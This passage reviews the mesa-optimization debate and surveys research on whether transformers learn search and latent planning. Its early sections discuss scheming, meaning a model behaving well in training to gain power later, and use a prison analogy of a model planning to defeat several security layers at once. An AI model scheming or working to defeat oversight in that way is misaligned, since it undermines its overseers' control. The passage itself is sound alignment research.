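Barnett (2019), in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, objected that the definition seems to exclude humans, who were supposed to be the standard example. People usually consider at most three or four alternatives, so their choices depend mostly on heuristics. Barnett saw little reason to believe that the brain compares even those few alternatives against an explicit objective.

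Barnett also argued that a model can pursue the wrong goal without any search. A simple network trained in a game with keys and chests might follow a wall until it sees a key and then move toward the key, because keys are a good proxy for reward in training. Barnett preferred the term "malign generalization", which means that a system does something so bad in deployment that its developers would rather it had failed completely.

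One of the paper's authors was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but wanted to keep the claim that a system's own goals generally differ from the reward that training used to select it. Shah was also most concerned about goal-directed systems with the wrong goal, whether or not they search, and thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would fit the paper's definition. This is compatible with Shah's earlier prediction if Shah was using "optimizer" more broadly there.

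Another commenter argued that even occasional search matters, and gave the example of a prison with five layers of security, each 90% reliable. A prisoner who would leave only if every door happened to be open has a one in 100,000 chance of getting out. A prisoner who spends an hour a day planning an escape will look for a way to make all five layers fail at once, even if the two behave identically for the other 23 hours. On this view, a model that mostly uses heuristics could still carry the risks of a mesa-optimizer, so the question is whether training produces any search in pursuit of a misaligned goal.

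### What follows from a larger set of algorithms

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticized the argument that models are likely to scheme, or behave well during training in order to gain power later, because so many different goals would motivate scheming. They replied that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks can't generalize, because far more functions fit a training set and fail on new data than fit it and succeed. Yet trained networks usually do generalize.

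Hubinger replied that one should count the programs or parameter settings that implement functions, rather than the functions themselves. Simple functions have many more implementations than complex ones, so counting this way predicts that networks will generalize. Hubinger thought it could still support concern about scheming.

Hubinger and colleagues argued that a model able to implement a broader set of algorithms is more likely to become a mesa-optimizer, provided that training rewards one. Suppose a larger network adds ten search procedures and 9,990 collections of heuristics, all of which fit the training data. If training is equally likely to find each of these, it has a 0.1% chance of finding a search procedure. If the ten search procedures occupy half of the parameter settings that fit the data, and training picks among those settings at random, the chance is 50%. We therefore can't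 infer much from the number of algorithms unless we know how much of the parameter space each one occupies. Gradient descent may also reach some regions of that space much more easily than others.

### Where the two sides differ

How hard the conditions are to meet depends on what counts as an optimizer. If controllers count, gradient descent should have little trouble reaching one, because a controller can start as a crude rule and improve gradually. Reachability is a much more serious obstacle if the definition requires explicit search over alternatives. Critics who doubt that mesa-optimizers will appear often mean only this narrower kind, and many of them still worry about models with the wrong goals.

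The disagreement about network size is substantive. Hubinger's argument from double descent implies that larger networks should remain biased toward compressed solutions, possibly including search. The commenter on chess expected a larger network to replace search with heuristics. Both could be right about different tasks, since a network can store what it needs to solve a single maze far more easily than what it needs to play chess.

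The commenters said much less about whether small training steps can lead to search. Their dispute over built-in knowledge is relevant because a search that needs a lot of knowledge has more parts for training to assemble. Even if the model acquires that knowledge early because it also helps heuristics, reaching search still depends on whether the first crude comparison of options improves on the heuristics already in place.

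## What proofs and experiments show about finding search, and about model size

Researchers have since tested parts of the 2019 argument by training transformers on graph problems. A graph consists of vertices and the edges that link some of them, and the problem of finding a path through one has a known exact solution. Researchers can therefore work out which models can represent the solution, then check whether training finds it.

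### Whether training finds an algorithm that the model can represent

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained transformers to predict whether a path joins each pair of vertices in a graph. The input is a matrix A with a 1 for each pair that shares an edge and for each vertex paired with itself. Multiplying A by itself gives the exact answer, because an entry of Aᵏ is positive only if a path of at most k edges joins the two vertices.

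The proofs concern a simplified transformer in which each layer appends its result to its input. A layer in effect multiplies three copies of its stored information together, so if that information covers distances up to d, the output covers distances up to 3d. Starting from a distance of 1, L layers therefore reach a distance of 3ᴸ. Ye and colleagues proved that a simple choice of weights solves every graph within this limit, but that any choice of nonnegative weights fails on some graph with a distance of 3ᴸ + 1. Trained models were reliable up to a distance of 9 with two layers and 27 with three, even though their weights could be negative.

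The paper calls this distance the model's "capacity". Unlike model capacity in the 2019 sense, it concerns only what the weights can represent.

Ye and colleagues trained standard two-layer transformers on a billion random graphs with 20 vertices. The models got almost every new graph of the same kind entirely right, but scored near zero on graphs made of two separate ten-vertex chains. These graphs are within the two-layer limit, since the ends of each chain are nine edges apart. The models also failed on graphs made of two separate groups of ten vertices, with every vertex connected directly to all the others in its group. Changing the training settings and adding layers did not help.

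The models had learned a shortcut. If a model treats all vertices alike, regardless of label, each layer's weights split into two parts, which the paper calls channels. The algorithmic channel combines information only between vertices that share neighbors, and so computes powers of A. The heuristic channel uses only totals, such as how many edges each vertex has, and not where the edges lead. It predicts a path between any two vertices with many edges. This is often right in a random graph, but it is wrong for the two separate groups, because every vertex has many edges but no path connects the groups.

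Which channel wins depends on the training data. Training weakens the heuristic channel when the following expression, averaged over the training graphs, is positive, and strengthens it when the expression is negative:

Σ D (over unconnected pairs) − Σ D(1 − φ)/φ (over connected pairs).

D is how much the channel raises a pair's score, and φ is the model's current predicted probability that a path connects the pair. For equal D, a connected pair counts 99 times as much as an unconnected one if φ is 0.01, but about a hundredth as much if φ is 0.99.

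Early in training, φ is low for most connected pairs, so both channels grow. In a one-layer model, this phase took about 200 of 10,000 steps. Once the model gets the easy pairs right, those pairs stop strengthening the shortcut, and its false predictions between unconnected vertices begin to weaken it. But the algorithmic channel cannot connect vertices further apart than the limit. Only the shortcut can raise φ for these pairs, so they keep strengthening it if the data contain many of them.

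Removing the graphs beyond the limit takes away this support, and standard two-layer transformers trained on the remaining graphs did generalize to the two chains. Keeping a small share of graphs beyond the limit did no harm, but removing too many graphs hurt generalization. For example, a one-layer model, whose limit is three, failed at distance three when its training graphs stopped at distance two.

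Training can miss an algorithm that the model can represent, even when a gradual path leads to it. Ye and colleagues proved that strengthening the algorithmic channel never increases the model's error when the heuristic channel is at zero. The obstacle was a competing heuristic rather than the gap in the path that Hubinger and colleagues had worried about. The proofs assume nonnegative weights and equal treatment of all vertices, so the evidence for standard transformers is experimental. The learned algorithm is far from a mesa-optimizer, because it works out every connection at once and never uses an objective to choose among paths.

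Earlier theory studied a case with a clearer objective. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald and colleagues gave transformers example inputs and outputs and asked for the output to a new input. They showed that one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the operation that transformers use to combine information across their input, can perform a step of gradient descent on the squared error over the examples. Trained models came close to this solution. Zheng and colleagues proved in 2024 that training a one-layer linear model leads to such a step under certain conditions on the data, but does not lead to plain gradient descent in general. MesaNet, from 2025, builds a stronger solver into the layer instead of relying on training to find one. The 2019 definition counts gradient descent as optimization, so the learned gradient descent step is arguably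 the closest of these learned algorithms to a mesa-optimizer. However, a single step is a very limited search, and the squared error is implicit in the layer's arithmetic rather than represented in the model and used to guide the search.

### Whether larger models find search more easily

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses a task closer to search. The model receives a list of one-way edges, a start vertex and a goal vertex, and must name the next vertex on a path to the goal. The difficulty depends on the lookahead, which is roughly the number of steps the model must look ahead to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

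Random graphs seldom require much lookahead. A six-layer model trained on them scored 93% at a lookahead of four but 26% at five. The researchers built a balanced training set in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common and simple shortcuts did not work. A model trained on this set scored at least 96% at every lookahead.

In the trained model, each vertex's representation records which other vertices it can reach. Each layer merges these records, so the distance they cover can double with each layer. Saparov and colleagues identified this procedure in at least 92% of the examples they analyzed at each lookahead, compared with at most 5% for an untrained network. This procedure is closer to the 2019 definition than computing connectivity is, since the model picks a step because it leads to a goal. But the goal is part of each input, and nothing suggests that the model has an objective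 of its own that persists across problems.

Even with balanced data, the share of training runs that learned the task fell toward zero as the graphs grew. The researchers tested this with eight-layer models, using 14 random starting points for each of several maximum graph sizes from 8 to 50 vertices. They then fixed the maximum at 31 vertices and varied the models from 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters, with four runs per size. Larger models reached an early plateau sooner, but the training needed to get past it showed no clear relation to model size.

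This is fairly direct evidence on whether capacity makes search easier to reach. If larger networks started out with something closer to a search procedure, as the lottery ticket argument suggests, they should have left the plateau sooner. But these models were all small by the standards of language models, and the researchers enlarged them by widening their layers. Adding layers might have had a different effect.

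Size can also help a model without leading it to search. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained models on pairs of vertices from one fixed graph, so the models had to learn the graph itself. In a grid whose edges all point up or to the right, a path exists whenever the goal is neither below nor to the left of the start, so a model can answer by comparing coordinates without tracing a path. Larger models did better on grids with 100 vertices, and their accuracy approached 100%. On ten separate chains with 100 vertices in total, where no such simple comparison works, larger models did no better. Roy and Saparov attribute the improvement on grids to the coordinate heuristic, but they did not examine the models' internals to confirm this. If they are right, the larger models learned a better heuristic, much as the commenter on chess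 had expected.

Evidence from language models gives more support to the idea that size favors mesa-optimization. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tests Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for latent planning, which is planning that a model does not write out. The paper's definition requires the model to have an internal representation of a later word, and this representation must cause the model both to produce that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning).

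One of their tests uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate the noun to choose correctly between "a" and "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Its performance on these cases fell when the researchers set its internal features for the coming noun to zero, which shows that those features contributed to the choice. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often failed, but strengthening the same kind of features fivefold greatly improved their answers, so they seem to have had the beginnings of the mechanism.

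The models planned much less when they wrote rhyming couplets. The largest completed about 60% of couplets with a correct rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced that model's representation of the rhyme sound with a different one, it produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the rhyme fit the new sound no better than the original words had, so the model was keeping track of the sound without building the line toward it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pre-training puts little pressure on models to plan, because the training text supplies the correct preceding words even when the model would have chosen badly. Reinforcement learning may create more pressure because the model has to continue from its own mistakes, but they did not test this.

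The effect of size also varies between model families. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In all three families, larger models held more information about the coming rhyme in their internal state at the end of a couplet's first line. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme in up to 63% of completions. It had almost no effect in any other model, including Llama-3.1-70B, which kept relying on the rhyme word itself. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but the difference was large, and a separate method gave the same pattern for the largest model in each family. Finding information about the rhyme in a model's internal state is therefore weak evidence of planning unless researchers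 also show that the model uses it.

Neither study found a model that compares several possible words and selects one by an internal objective, so growth in latent planning is not yet evidence that size favors mesa-optimizers. The look-ahead in Leela's chess network is closer to this kind of search, since it has parallel pathways for candidate moves.

### Whether written memory helps

Hubinger and colleagues expected a model that can store intermediate results to be more likely to search. Saparov and colleagues tested something similar by letting models take written steps. In one version, the model sees a record of a depth-first search and has to predict the next vertex. This kind of search follows one branch at a time, backtracking at dead ends, until it reaches the goal. Three layers were enough to learn this task at every graph size tested, but a model that searches within a single forward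 pass needs more layers to look further ahead.

Written memory reduced the depth that search requires, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. With graphs of up to 35 vertices, larger models learned from fewer examples but needed more total computation. Larger models had no advantage in another version, where the model had to select a visited vertex with unexplored neighbors and then name one of those neighbors.

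Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search from written traces. One part of the second layer gives a high score to each neighbor of the current vertex and cancels the score if that neighbor is already in the trace. Another part gives a lower score to the vertex from which the search arrived, so the model backtracks only when no unvisited neighbor remains. Training produces this priority because, with training time t, the score for unvisited neighbors grows roughly as 2 log t and the backtracking score as log t. All the training traces came from one shape of graph with different labels, yet the model's error approaches zero on every graph with the same number of vertices.

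Ma and Sojoudi made training much easier in their proof by fixing the first layer and parts of the second, and by carefully choosing the traces and starting weights. The learned procedure also does not use the goal to choose among unvisited neighbors, and it stops when it reaches the goal.

They also designed deeper models that do use the goal, by checking which neighbors can reach it within a certain number of steps. A model with k layers can look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead, which is 5 steps with five layers and 129 with ten. This method is much closer to search in the 2019 sense, because the model compares options by whether they lead to a goal. But the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

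A written trace shows the model what to do at every step, whereas reinforcement learning may reward only the final answer. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied training on the final answer alone, using a graph made of two separate chains. The model is given a starting vertex and has to name the end of that vertex's chain. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can do this in one step for chains of every length, but a one-layer model can do it by writing down each vertex in turn.

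Whether reinforcement learning finds this method depends on the training examples. If a fixed share of them start close to the end of a chain, the training time needed grows only polynomially with the chain's length. If all of them start far away, the model's behavior barely changes even after exponentially long training. Early in training, the model sometimes jumps to another part of the graph, and on a long route it almost certainly does so at least once. It is then about equally likely to finish on either chain, so the reward gives almost no information about which steps were good. Short routes provide a usable signal, and the method learned from them also works on long ones.

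Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations. Training only on problems of difficulty 15 gave 52.9% accuracy on new problems of that difficulty, while training on a mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15 gave 96.2%. Even a mixture that stopped at 10 gave 91.6%. This supports the idea that reachability matters, since easier examples let training find a method that the model could already represent.

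The theoretical task does not require search, however, because a chain has no branches to choose between. Reinforcement learning made backward steps rarer, since they only lengthen the route. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of theory to branching trees that the model has to discover as it moves.

Models can also backtrack without writing anything down. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examined multiple-choice answers from a model that reasons through a series of internal states. In 32% of cases, the model favored one answer for at least three steps in a row and later changed to another. In 72% of these changes, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. The new answer was correct in 52% of the changes. Accuracy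 was 34% higher in cases with such a change, although this comparison does not establish that backtracking caused the improvement. Moving between candidate answers resembles selection more than following a chain does. But the cause of the changes is unknown, so they could come from a search guided by an internal objective or from further processing that corrects a first impression.
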